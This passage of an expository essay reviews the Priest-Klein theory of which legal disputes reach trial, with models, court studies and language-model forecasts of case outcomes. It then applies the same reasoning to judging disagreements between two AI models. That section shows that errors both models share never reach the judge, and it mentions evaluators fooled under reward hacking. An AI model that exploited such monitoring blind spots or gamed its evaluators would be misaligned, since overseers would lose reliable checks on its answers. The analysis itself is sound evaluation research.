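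K + L(1 − W) > 1

With K at 0.8 and 40% of disputes going to trial, a win rate below 50% would be enough to reject it. But if only 10% of disputes go to trial, K would have to be above 0.9, meaning the extra cost of a trial would have to exceed nine tenths of the damages. Few real disputes have trial costs that high. A researcher would also need to know the parties' costs and stakes, which court records seldom contain.

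Gelbach does not think this defeats Priest and Klein's model. The screening and signalling models explain how the parties bargain, but they assume that one side, chosen in advance, makes the only offer and that the other cannot make a counteroffer. Whoever makes that offer captures the whole gain from settling, so both sides would want to make it.

### When both sides know something

Assuming that only one side is informed is as artificial as assuming that both are equally informed. Klerman and colleagues give the example of an employee who sues for discrimination after losing her job. She knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer knows more about how her work compared with that of others. Each also has some of the other's information, because the employer can question the supervisor and she saw some of her colleagues' work.

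Selection can favour each side in a different way. In an earlier model by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, the plaintiff knows the size of her loss and the defendant knows how likely he is to be liable. Klerman and colleagues explain that the plaintiff tends to settle when her loss is small, and the defendant tends to settle when he is likely to lose. The disputes that go to trial therefore tend to involve large losses and weak claims.

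In Klerman and colleagues' version of Priest and Klein's model, the side that makes the only offer wins more than half of the trials, even though close calls are still the most likely to go to trial. With each side's costs at a third of the damages, plaintiffs won 68% of trials in one version where they made the only offer. If defendants made it, plaintiffs would win 32%. The bias remains even when the parties predict outcomes more accurately. Klerman and colleagues prove that, if the parties ignore how disputes are distributed, shrinking their errors moves the win rate towards the same lopsided figure. If each side is equally likely to make the offer, the two biases cancel and plaintiffs win 50%.

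They also tried a procedure in which neither side moves first and each submits a secret figure to a neutral third party. If the plaintiff's demand is no higher than the defendant's offer, they settle at the midpoint. Otherwise they go to trial. When equally confident parties bargain equally hard, the win rate returns to 50% in the limit, provided that courts are equally likely to err in favour of either side. But the same rules also allow a plaintiff to demand the same high sum whatever her case is worth. Defendants then settle the claims they expect to lose, so nearly all the trials involve weak claims.

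This partly supports Priest and Klein's prediction. The fifty-percent limit can still hold when both sides have private information, but it fails when there is an imbalance in bargaining, and a researcher who has only the verdicts cannot see how the parties bargained.

A 50% win rate does not prove that the cases were close either. In a model by Daniel Friedman and Donald Wittman, the parties make the same kind of secret offers, but neither can infer anything about the other's information from its own. If trials are cheap, the clearest cases are the most likely to go to trial. Plaintiffs still win half of them, because the cases they are very likely to win exactly offset the ones they are very likely to lose.

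### What a change in the win rate reveals

Shavell's result concerns the level of the win rate at one time. To answer a more modest question, such as whether a new law helped plaintiffs, a researcher may need only the direction of a change in the win rate. Klerman and Lee argue that selection is only partial, so it reduces such changes without eliminating them. Their argument covers screening and signalling models as well as Priest and Klein's.

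In the screening example with an even spread of risks, plaintiffs would win 50% of all disputes but win only 40% of trials. Suppose a new law makes strong claims more common, so that the number of disputes with a given chance of success is proportional to that chance. Plaintiffs would now win 67% of all disputes. The cutoff rises only from 80% to 82%, and the win rate at trial rises to 55%. Trial verdicts therefore reflect most of the improvement, rising 15 percentage points compared with 17 for all disputes.

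How much a law changes the win rate at trial depends on which disputes it affects. In the example with two groups, a law that raises every defendant's risk by 10 percentage points raises the win rate from 20% to 30%. A law that moves defendants from the low-risk group to the high-risk group leaves the win rate unchanged as long as some low-risk defendants remain, because only they go to trial.

Gelbach shows that a law that helps plaintiffs can lower their win rate at trial. His example has three groups of defendants. The table below adds figures to it, using 12 disputes with damages of 100 and trial costs of 10 for each side.

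| | Defendants with 20%, 50% and 80% risk | Win rate if all went to trial | Best demand | Win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old law | 4, 4, 4 | 50% | 90 | 35% |
| New law moves three from 20% to 80% | 1, 4, 7 | 65% | 90 | 44% |
| New law moves three from 20% to 50% | 1, 7, 4 | 57.5% | 60 | 20% |

Both changes help plaintiffs. In the last row, however, the middle group is so large that the plaintiff does better by lowering her demand and settling with it. Only the weakest claims still go to trial, and the win rate falls from 35% to 20%.

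Klerman and Lee's proof for the screening model does not cover this case. It assumes that the new law increases the frequency of strong claims by a larger factor than that of middling ones, and the frequency of middling claims by a larger factor than that of weak ones. In the last row, the 50% group grows by three quarters while the 80% group stays the same. Klerman and Lee acknowledge this exception, but Gelbach's doubt about whether their conditions can be checked applies here, because this condition concerns all disputes and researchers see only the tried ones.

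He makes a similar objection to their proof for Priest and Klein's model. The proof requires the distribution of disputes to be log-concave. The bell curve is log-concave, but Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom is not, although the two look almost identical on a graph. This objection is weaker than the example in the table, because log-concavity is sufficient but not necessary, and a distribution so close to the bell curve would probably still give the right answer.

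Schweizer's *Litigated Cases* (2016) supports the view that selection is partial. In a model simple enough to calculate the win rate directly, plaintiffs win 50% of trials only if the defendant's fault is uniformly distributed, meaning every degree of fault is equally common. With any other distribution, the mix of disputes affects the verdicts.

The verdicts therefore provide some information, but using it requires knowing from another source which party was better informed and how the parties bargained. In the table below, "up" means that the plaintiff win rate at trial is higher than it would have been if every dispute had gone to trial, and "down" means that it is lower.

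| Kind of filter | Cases that reach the judge | Pull on the plaintiff win rate | What may be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides estimate equally well, have equal stakes and settle whenever both would gain | Mostly close calls | Towards 50% as the parties become more accurate | The level reveals little about all disputes, but a rise or fall may show which side a new law helped |
| The defendant knows more | Mostly cases the defendant is likelier to win | Down | Plaintiffs would have won a larger share of all disputes than they won at trial |
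| The plaintiff knows more | Mostly cases the plaintiff is likelier to win | Up | Plaintiffs would have won a smaller share of all disputes than they won at trial |
| Both know something, and one side makes the only offer | Mostly close calls, tilted towards the side that makes the offer | Towards the side that makes the offer | A lopsided win rate does not show that the cases were lopsided |
| Both know something, and they bargain on equal terms | Close calls in most versions, but clear cases in some | Towards 50% | A win rate of 50% does not show that the cases were close |
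| Unknown | Any | Either way | The win rate alone reveals nothing about the settled cases |

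## Testing the selection claim against court records

Most tests of Priest and Klein's theory use the plaintiff win rate at trial, because anyone can look it up. Researchers tend to count a rate near 50% as evidence for the theory and a rate such as 20% or 80% as evidence against it. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all such studies have found a rate other than 50%, but they also explain why these findings do little to show whether the theory is correct.

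### Why a fifty-percent win rate is a poor test

No researcher can observe the fifty-percent limit, because at the limit there are no trials to count. Priest and Klein assumed that 99% of cases settle, so they thought American courts came close to the limit. The actual settlement rate is around two thirds.

Settlement rates also vary widely between courts. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) found that 84% of cases settled in New York state courts, using reports that lawyers must file when they work for a share of the proceeds. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) found that only 24% of cases settled in Taiwan. Priest and Klein's model predicts a 50% win rate only in the limit, as the share of cases that courts decide approaches zero. Courts in Taiwan decide about three quarters of cases, so a win rate of 80%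 there does not contradict the model.

The fifty-percent bias hypothesis does apply away from the limit, but testing it requires knowing how the settled cases would have been decided, which trial verdicts don't show. Suppose plaintiffs win 30% of trials. This supports the hypothesis if they would have won 10% of all disputes had every dispute been tried, and contradicts it if they would have won 45%.

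Both fifty-percent hypotheses also assume that the two sides have equal stakes, which researchers can seldom check. Chang and Hubbard describe a study by J. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato of Japanese lawsuits over fatal car crashes, which found that plaintiffs won 80% of judgments. Ramseyer and Nakazato kept the theory and looked for differences in the parties' costs and attitudes to risk that would reconcile it with this figure. Because the theory can fit a win rate of 80% as easily as one of 50%, it needs a different kind of test.

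### Comparing settled cases with tried ones

The most direct test is to have someone judge the merits of both settled and tried cases. This is possible in medical malpractice because insurers keep a file on every claim, including those that never reach a court. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had physicians review a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers read the insurer's file and the medical records, then scored from 1 to 6 how confident they were that a medical error had caused the injury. A score of 4 or more counted as an error.

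Reviewers assessed 1,404 claims involving injuries and found errors in 889 of them. Only 10% of the claims with an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. Claims without an error therefore made up 37% of the total but more than half of the trials. Plaintiffs won 21% of verdicts, whereas 61% of the claims resolved out of court ended in a payment.

This is strong evidence that tried cases differ from settled ones, though the size of the difference is less certain. The reviewers could see how each claim had ended and had instructions to ignore it, but a physician who knew that a jury had cleared the surgeon may have been more likely to find no error, which would exaggerate the difference. Reviewers also disagreed fairly often. When a second physician reviewed a tenth of the files, agreement on whether an error had occurred was 0.63 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement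 and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.80 when the researchers left out the claims that the first reviewer had called close.

Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, analysed the same number of claims from five insurers and looked for outcomes that did not match the merits, such as a payment without an error. The odds of a mismatch were significantly higher when reviewers thought the question of error was close. This fits Priest and Klein's assumption that cases near the decision standard are the hardest to predict.

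To find verdicts in settled cases, rather than physicians' opinions of them, researchers have to go back to the thirteenth century, as Klerman did in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*. In medieval England, victims or their relatives brought most prosecutions, and they could drop the case in return for payment. From 1218 to 1222, and again after 1239, judges usually disregarded such settlements and sent the accused to a jury. They could do this without a prosecutor because jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts already.

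In one case from Bedfordshire in 1247, John son of Benedict accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding him and having him falsely imprisoned. By the time the royal judges arrived, the parties had settled and John no longer wanted to prosecute. The jurors reported the settlement, but also that Ivo had struck John with a hatchet, taken him home by boat, and put a blanket and some linen on him to make him look like a thief. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

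Juries found the accused guilty as charged in 82% of settled cases, but in only 37% of the cases the parties litigated to the end. Klerman and Lee's 2025 review reverses these figures, giving 82% for the litigated cases. The original study is clear, and only its figures fit the review's remark that the study found a low plaintiff win rate at trial.

Priest and Klein would predict the low conviction rate if defendants had more at stake than prosecutors, and here they probably did. A convicted defendant usually paid a large fine, but the money went to the king, so the prosecutor gained little from a conviction beyond satisfaction and avoiding a small fine for false prosecution. The accused also knew better than anyone what he had done, so private information could explain the low rate equally well.

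Klerman's records also contain cases that the prosecutor dropped without a settlement, and juries said the accused was innocent in 74% of these. The cases that did not go to a contested trial therefore included both the strongest claims, which settled, and many of the weakest, which prosecutors dropped. A researcher who treated them as one group would miss much of the selection.

Many of the medieval records lack a verdict or do not show whether the parties settled. Klerman calculates that the missing cases could erase the difference only if they were implausibly unlike the recorded ones. Juries sometimes convicted the accused of a lesser offence, a result that Priest and Klein's model does not allow for. Jurors may have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt, which would inflate the 82%.

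One modern comparison found almost no selection. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used the New York lawyers' reports, which record settlement amounts as well as trial awards. They multiplied the awards by the overall probability that a plaintiff wins at trial and compared the results with the settlements. The averages and distributions were nearly the same. Every existing model of litigation predicted some selection, so they developed a new one to account for the result.

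The finding is an exception, but it concerns what claims are worth, which depends on both their strength and their size. A claim with a 25% chance of winning $400,000 has the same expected value as one with a 50% chance of winning $200,000. If weak but large claims went to trial while strong but small ones settled, the two groups could have the same average value even though the tried cases were weaker. The malpractice reviewers and the medieval juries judged the merits directly, so this problem does not affect their results.

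Other courts do show selection by size. Leandra Lederman's study of the US Tax Court, cited by Klerman and Lee, found that cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial. Chang and Hubbard found a similar pattern in Taiwan, where, within each of the three types of court procedure, settlement rates fell as the amount in dispute rose. The trial condition predicts this because most Taiwanese lawyers charge a flat fee, so the cost of a trial stays roughly the same while the damages grow. The threshold (C − S)/J therefore falls, and a smaller disagreement is enough to prevent a settlement.

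### Comparing courts with different trial rates

Researchers without information on settled cases can still compare groups of cases that go to trial at different rates. If Priest and Klein are right, the plaintiff win rate should be closest to 50% where trials are rarest.

Waldfogel made this comparison across case types and judges in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only about a tenth of cases were tried, but their win rates were often far above or below 50% where trials were common. Chance would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since a win rate based on few trials varies more. In 1998 Waldfogel compared early and late stages of litigation and found that win rates moved towards 50% as cases progressed. If private information were the cause, they should have moved towards 0 or 100%.

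Waldfogel also inferred the parties' stakes from the trial and win rates: plaintiffs had more to gain in contract and property cases, while defendants had more to lose in tort cases (claims for injuries and other wrongs). These estimates are plausible, but they come from the same figures they help to explain. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, therefore gathered separate evidence on the decision standard, the parties' uncertainty and their stakes. The model fitted four of six case types. To explain the other two, they had to assume that plaintiffs were less certain than defendants, which gives up Priest and Klein's assumption that both sides estimate equally well.

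Theodore Eisenberg reached a less favourable conclusion in 1990. He compared plaintiff win rates across federal districts and case types and found that their spread did not match what chance would produce if every true rate were 50%. This is convincing evidence against the claim that plaintiffs always win about half of trials, but Priest and Klein predicted that result only when the parties have equal stakes and estimate their chances very accurately.

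Chang and Hubbard tested whether the theory works outside the United States, using 476,709 cases from Taiwan. Taiwan has no American-style exchange of evidence before trial, so private information should last longer there, which should favor the theories that rival Priest and Klein's. Plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in about 86% of the cases that a court decided. Chang and Hubbard grouped the cases by court, procedure and subject, and compared the settlement rate in each group with how far the win rate was from 50%.

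Groups with more settlements did have win rates closer to 50%, but the effect was small. When Chang and Hubbard left out debt collection, a settlement rate 10 percentage points higher went with a win rate about 1 point closer to 50%. They found no effect in cases worth more than $75,000, which they chose to resemble American federal cases.

Default judgments can also produce the effect without any bargaining. A court gives one when the defendant does not respond, and roughly 70% of Taiwanese debt cases end this way. Because nobody contests them, these cases combine a very high plaintiff win rate with few settlements. Including debt cases nearly doubles the measured effect. Chang and Hubbard were right to exclude them, but about 17% of the remaining cases also ended in default, so defaults may explain some of the remaining effect.

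Chang and Hubbard expected private information to matter more in tort cases than in contract cases, since a defendant knows how careful he was and the injured person may not. Consistent with this, tort win rates were about 4 percentage points further from 50% than contract win rates. But the result reversed when they counted a partial victory as half a win instead of a full one. This choice matters a great deal because, under Taiwanese rules, a plaintiff who claims $100 and receives one cent has won in part.

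In an American study described by Klerman and Lee, Peter Siegelman and John Donohue used recessions to test another part of the theory, the no-inferences hypothesis. Workers who lose their jobs in a recession have trouble finding new ones, so more of them sue for discrimination, including some with weak claims. If selection kept the mix of disputes from affecting win rates, plaintiffs would win as often in recessions as at other times. Siegelman and Donohue found that they won less often.

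Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller examined why win rates differ between types of case. Plaintiffs won 3.8% less often when the defendant had more at stake, as Priest and Klein predicted. But a difference that large would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time even if stakes had no effect. Several other factors had clearer effects, including private information and whether the parties disagreed about the amount of damages rather than liability.

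### Forecasting Supreme Court decisions

All these studies use the outcomes of cases to infer what the parties could have expected. But if plaintiffs win half of a group of trials, each case may have been a toss-up, or half may have been certain wins and the rest certain losses. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by forecasting each case before the decision.

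Stiglitz trained a language model on US Supreme Court cases from the 2010 through 2023 terms. The model used the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the transcripts of oral argument to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. Stiglitz combined these into a probability for each case and tested the forecasts on 56 cases from the following term. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 46 of them, or 82%. A crowd of human forecasters scored 76% that term, and guessing "reverse" every time would have scored 73%.

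The forecast probabilities of reversal averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Very few cases looked like certain losses for either side. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein.

The model was right 82% of the time, which is more often than such uncertain forecasts imply. A 60% forecast of reversal counts as correct whenever the Court reverses, but if the probabilities are accurate, such forecasts will be wrong in two cases out of five. For forecasts spread around 65% in the way Stiglitz describes, the expected accuracy is only about 67%, or 38 cases out of 56. The model got 46 right. Luck would rarely produce so large a difference, so the forecasts were probably too close to 50%. The model was also right every time it was at least 75% confident, though it should have been wrong occasionally. The cases were therefore probably less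 close than the forecasts suggest.

A cluster of middling forecasts also doesn't show by itself that the cases were close. A model based only on how often the Court reverses would give every case the same probability, so it would identify no certain losers either. Stiglitz's model clearly used more information than that when it included the oral arguments. Without them, its accuracy fell to 71%, slightly worse than always guessing "reverse". Parties deciding whether to settle do not have the transcript either, so the outcome may well have been uncertain when they had to choose, but the low accuracy could also reflect a weak model.

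The Court chooses its own cases, which creates a further difficulty. The justices refuse most requests to hear an appeal, and they tend to accept cases that they think the lower court got wrong, because confirming a decision is seldom worth their time. Stiglitz uses this tendency to explain why the forecasts centre on 65% instead of 50%. The Court's selection of cases could also explain why so few are one-sided. The justices often take cases in which precedents or laws conflict, so their cases would be hard even if no one settled lawsuits.

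Stiglitz suggests separating the effect of settlement from that of the justices' choice of cases by training a model on information available for all appeals and comparing the cases that reached the Supreme Court with those that stopped earlier. Until someone does this, the forecasts are better evidence about how the justices choose cases than about which disputes settle.

### Forecasting 102,721 lawsuits

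Ordinary courts cannot choose their cases in this way. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) studied them on a much larger scale, using a random sample of 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 American states. A language model extracted facts from each of 835,190 filings and court orders. At each filing, a statistical model estimated the probabilities that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record by then.

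Lera and colleagues trained the model on the older cases and tested it on the most recent fifth. It predicted the correct outcome for 61% of filings, while always predicting a settlement would have been correct for 45%. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, that prediction was correct at least 95% of the time, but only one filing in twenty had a probability that high.

To measure how hard a case was to predict, they used entropy, which is low when a forecast favours one outcome strongly and high when it spreads the probability evenly. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three outcomes, the entropy is:

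H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

| Plaintiff wins | Plaintiff loses | Settlement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.80 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |

Average entropy rose from about 0.77 among the earliest filings to 0.88 among the latest because only long cases have late filings, and long cases were harder to predict from the start. When Lera and colleagues compared cases of the same length, the increase disappeared. Easy cases had ended early, through settlement, default or dismissal, leaving the hard ones. This resembles the selection that Priest and Klein described, except that it operates throughout a lawsuit and not only at the decision to go to trial.

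The settlement results fit Priest and Klein's model less well. The model predicts that the clearest cases settle most often, but Lera and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the most predictable filings came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to moderate entropy and fell to about a third for the least predictable filings. They suggest that many clear cases involve no bargaining, because a defendant who is bound to lose may not respond and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. Taiwan's debt cases show the same pattern.

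Lera and colleagues warn that their measure, entropy, produces part of this pattern by itself because it includes the probability of settlement. A forecast with very low entropy is nearly always a confident forecast of a win or a loss, so few of those cases will settle. A forecast with the highest possible entropy gives settlement a probability of one third, which is close to the share they observed.

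For the same reason, entropy does not measure closeness as Priest and Klein understood it. In the table, a case that is certain to go to judgment and equally likely to be won or lost scores 0.69. A case that will probably settle scores 0.80, so it counts as harder, even though the plaintiff is twice as likely to lose it as to win it. Lera and colleagues propose a measure based only on the chances of winning and losing, which would avoid this problem.

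The way Lera and colleagues recorded outcomes adds to the uncertainty. If a court file showed only that a case had been dismissed, they counted it as a loss for the plaintiff, even if the parties had settled privately. This may help explain why only 34% of their cases count as settled, half the usual American estimate. Chang and Hubbard, by contrast, counted every withdrawn case as a settlement. Lera and colleagues also did not separate trials from other judgments, so their data do not identify the cases that went to trial.

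Lera and colleagues compared two forecasters on the same cases. One used only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of parties. The other also used the text of the filings, the outcomes of similar cases, and the records of the judges and law firms. They sorted the filings into fifteen equal groups by entropy and counted how often the two forecasters predicted different outcomes.

| | Easiest group | Hardest group |
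|---|---|---|
| Forecasters disagree | 3% of filings | 45% of filings |
| Better-informed forecaster right when they disagree | 90% | About as often as the other |
| Less-informed forecaster right when they disagree | 2% | Slightly more often than the other |

If a judge saw only the filings on which the forecasters disagreed, fifteen would come from the hardest group for every one from the easiest. Disagreement therefore selects hard cases here, much as Priest and Klein expected disagreement between plaintiffs and defendants to do. Part of this difference is automatic, because Lera and colleagues sorted the filings by the better-informed forecaster's own uncertainty. When that forecaster gives one outcome a 90% chance, a forecaster with less information will usually make the same prediction, but when its first choice leads by only 36% to 33%, a small difference in information can reverse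 the order.

The forecasters rarely disagreed on easy cases, and when they did, the better-informed one was nearly always right. On the hardest cases, its extra information gave it no advantage. Lera and colleagues cannot tell whether the law leaves such cases open or whether the deciding facts never appear in the court file.

The forecasters were sometimes wrong even when they agreed. Their rate of disagreement rose steadily from 3% to 45% across the fifteen groups, so it averaged roughly a quarter. The better-informed forecaster was wrong on 39% of all filings. Even if it was wrong every time the two disagreed, they must have agreed on the wrong outcome in roughly one filing in seven.

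### Which hypotheses survive

The trial selection hypothesis has the strongest support. The physician and medieval jury studies both found large differences in merit between settled and tried cases, and only the New York comparison offers evidence against the hypothesis among the studies here.

The no-inferences hypothesis fails. Besides the evidence from recessions, Klerman and Lee cite many studies in which outcomes varied with a judge's race, gender or appointing president. These differences would not appear in the verdicts if selection cancelled every such influence.

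The evidence that unequal stakes affect who wins at trial is weaker than it first appears. Surgeons and medieval defendants had more to lose than their accusers and also knew more, so either difference could explain why they won most of their trials. Kessler, Meites and Miller tried to separate the two explanations, but their estimate for stakes was only borderline significant.

The fifty-percent limit has some indirect support from Waldfogel's comparisons and, less firmly, from Taiwan. The fifty-percent bias hypothesis does badly in the one modern setting that allows a rough check. In the malpractice study, plaintiffs won 43% of trials over claims with an error and 9% of those without. If juries had decided all 1,404 claims at those rates, plaintiffs would have won about 30%. If juries had agreed with the reviewers every time, plaintiffs would have won 63%. Both figures are closer to 50%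 than the 21% they actually won at trial, so selection seems to have moved the win rate away from 50%. Priest and Klein predicted a move towards 50% only for equal stakes, so this result does not refute them, but it is a reason not to assume such a move in a real court.

The idea that close cases are the most likely to go to trial is still plausible, but it is less certain than the existence of selection. Lera and colleagues found that hard cases last longer, not that they are more likely to go to trial. In the malpractice trials, weak claims were overrepresented, but close ones were not clearly so. Data like the malpractice reviewers', which recorded both how close each claim was and whether it ended in a verdict, would allow a direct test.

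## Reading a record of judged disagreements

Researchers who use court records have to guess what the parties believed and how they bargained. Two models under a disagreement filter either give the same answer or don't, with no bargaining, so simple algebra is enough to work out what can be learned from the judge's record. Suppose for now that every question has a yes-or-no answer and that the judge always picks the right one. Real judges make mistakes, but the record would have a large gap even if they didn't.

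### Four groups of questions

Let e1 be the share of questions that model 1 gets wrong, e2 the share that model 2 gets wrong, and s the share that both get wrong (the shared error). A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The table divides 1,000 questions into four groups for e1 = 10%, e2 = 5%, and s = 3%.

| | Share of questions | Number in 1,000 | Does the judge see them? |
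|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 − e1 − e2 + s | 880 | No |
| Only model 1 wrong | e1 − s | 70 | Yes |
| Only model 2 wrong | e2 − s | 20 | Yes |
| Both wrong | s | 30 | No |

Adding the two groups that the judge sees gives the disagreement rate:

e1 + e2 − 2s

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derives the equivalent formula for the agreement rate, 1 − e1 − e2 + 2s.

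If model 1 is the less accurate of the two, model 2 wins whenever only model 1 is wrong. The better model's share of the verdicts is therefore:

(e1 − s)/(e1 + e2 − 2s)

In the table, model 2 wins 70 of the 90 contested cases, or 78%. Coverage, the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing, is:

1 − s/min(e1, e2)

Model 2 makes 50 errors, and model 1 disagrees with it on 20 of them. The other 30 don't reach the judge, so coverage is 40%.

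If the operator adopts the judge's choice on the contested cases and keeps the models' answer on the agreed ones, only the shared errors remain. That leaves 30 wrong answers in 1,000, compared with 50 if the operator had used model 2 alone. No other way of choosing between the models' answers can do better. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that any method that outputs one of the models' answers, including voting and debate, fails on every question that all the models get wrong.

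### How many errors two models can share

The two error rates limit s but do not determine it. Gorbett and colleagues use bounds named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, e1 + e2 − 1) ≤ s ≤ min(e1, e2)

Two models can't share more errors than the better one makes, and they must share some only if their error rates add up to more than 100%. Within these bounds, s depends on the error correlation ρ (rho), which is zero when the models' errors are independent:

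s = e1 × e2 + ρ × √(e1(1 − e1)) × √(e2(1 − e2))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance. The second is the extra overlap from a tendency to fail on the same questions.

Gorbett and colleagues give an example in which the error rates are 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, s is 0.5%; if they are not, it can be as high as 5%. The table adds a case in between.

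| Shared error (s) | Error correlation (ρ) | Disagreement rate | Better model's share of verdicts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 14% | 68% | 90% |
| 3% | 0.38 | 9% | 78% | 40% |
| 5% | 0.69 | 5% | 100% | 0% |

Each model is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, the models seldom disagree, and the same one is right every time they do. The weaker model therefore exposes none of the better model's errors, and the operator pays for two models and a judge but gets exactly the answers the better model would have given alone. Fewer disagreements can mean more hidden errors, so an operator who watched only the record might mistakenly prefer this row.

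The correlation cannot exceed 0.69 because model 1 makes twice as many errors as model 2, so at least half of model 1's errors are on questions that model 2 gets right. It could reach 1 only if both models failed on exactly the same questions.

A lower correlation does not guarantee less shared error, because a more independent model may be less accurate. Suppose the operator replaces model 1 with a model that is wrong 30% of the time, and the correlation falls from 0.38 to 0.2. Shared error rises from 3% to 3.5%, and coverage falls from 40% to 30%. The disagreement rate rises from 9% to 28%, so the judge has about three times as much work but catches fewer of the better model's errors.

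Gorbett and colleagues measure errors only on false claims, whereas e1, e2 and s here cover all questions. Their error rate is the share of false claims that a model accepts, and their shared error is the share that both models accept. They leave out true claims that a model wrongly rejects, although those also cause disagreements. Using their figures in the formulas above therefore gives results for false claims, not for a whole workload.

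The choice also affects what independence means. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) shows that errors can be independent among false claims and among true claims, yet correlated overall. Suppose half of all claims are false, and each model accepts 20% of the false ones but never rejects a true one. Each is then wrong on 10% of all claims. If their errors on false claims are independent, both models accept the same 4% of false claims, which is 2% of all claims. If their errors were independent across all claims, both would be wrong on only 1%.

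### Two explanations for the same record

Suppose that last year two models had error rates of 10% and 5%, and both were wrong on only 0.5% of questions. On 1,000 questions they disagreed 140 times, and the judge sided with the better model 95 times. Both models have since been updated. This year they disagree on 90 questions out of 1,000, and the better model wins 70. The table gives two possible explanations.

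| | Last year | This year, if both improved | This year, if neither improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 10% and 5% | 7.5% and 2.5% | 10% and 5% |
| Shared error | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Contested cases | 140 | 90 | 90 |
| Verdicts for each model | 95 and 45 | 70 and 20 | 70 and 20 |
| Coverage | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong answers that remain | 5 | 5 | 30 |

A perfect judge would produce the same record whether both models improved or neither did. If both improved, five wrong answers still go undetected, as before. If neither improved, the models now share 25 more errors, so 30 wrong answers go undetected.

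Analyzing the contested cases cannot distinguish between these explanations. If both models improved and we then reversed the true answers to 25 questions that both had answered correctly, both error rates and the shared error would rise by 2.5 percentage points, which gives the figures in the last column. The models' answers would not change, so the same 90 questions would reach the judge and get the same verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that one cannot determine from the models' answers alone how often both make the same self-consistent mistake.

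The operator could do the same with any number of the 910 agreed cases. The record is consistent with the models being right on all of them or wrong on all of them, so s could be anything from 0 to 91%.

The record does determine the difference between the error rates. Shared errors add equally to both, so the difference is 70 questions minus 20, or 5 percentage points, whatever s is. The record also shows that the error rates are at least 7% and 2%. A larger sample would make these figures more precise but would not narrow the range for s.

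When two models give conflicting answers to a question, at least one of them is wrong, even if no judge has ruled on it. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) bases an alarm on this fact. If two models disagree on 9% of yes-or-no questions, their error rates must add up to at least 9%, so at least one model is wrong at least 4.5% of the time. The alarm can't identify which one, and it can't detect a mistake that both models make.

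Knowing the better model's error rate on these questions would settle which explanation is right. If that rate were 5%, for example, s would have to be 3%. An audit of the agreed cases could supply the rate, but a rough figure from a benchmark would not be precise enough, because the two explanations differ by only 2.5 points.

Researchers often make an assumption instead, usually that the errors are independent. Platanios and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the agreement rates alone determine every error rate for three models that are each better than chance. Applying it to this year's verdicts gives error rates of 7.2% and 2.2% and a shared error of 0.15%. This shared error is less than a third of the true one if both models improved, and a twentieth of it if neither did.

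Without this assumption, there are more unknowns than equations. For N models, Platanios and colleagues count 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, including the rates at which several models err together, but only 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates. They therefore choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the data allow. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true rates on two real datasets, which is impressive without an answer key. But estimates that are off by a few points can't distinguish a shared error rate of 0.5% from one of 3%.

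Adding models does not solve the problem either. A third model may expose an error that the other two share, but not one that all three share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this for any number of evaluators that give numerical scores. Suppose every evaluator gives a long essay 8 points and a short one 6. The long essay may be two points better, or the essays may be equally good and every evaluator may overrate long ones. In both cases the scores are the same and the evaluators agree. Afrin and Shihab conclude that distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

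How often each pair of models fails together does not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each pair shares 30 errors. If every pair shares the same 30, all three models are wrong on those questions. If the three sets of 30 don't overlap, at least one model is right on every question. Chen proves that error rates and pairwise correlations cannot distinguish such cases.

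### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers face this problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. In discrepant resolution, they give everyone both tests and use a third test only on the people whose results differ. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises against estimating accuracy this way, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that the resulting estimates are biased.

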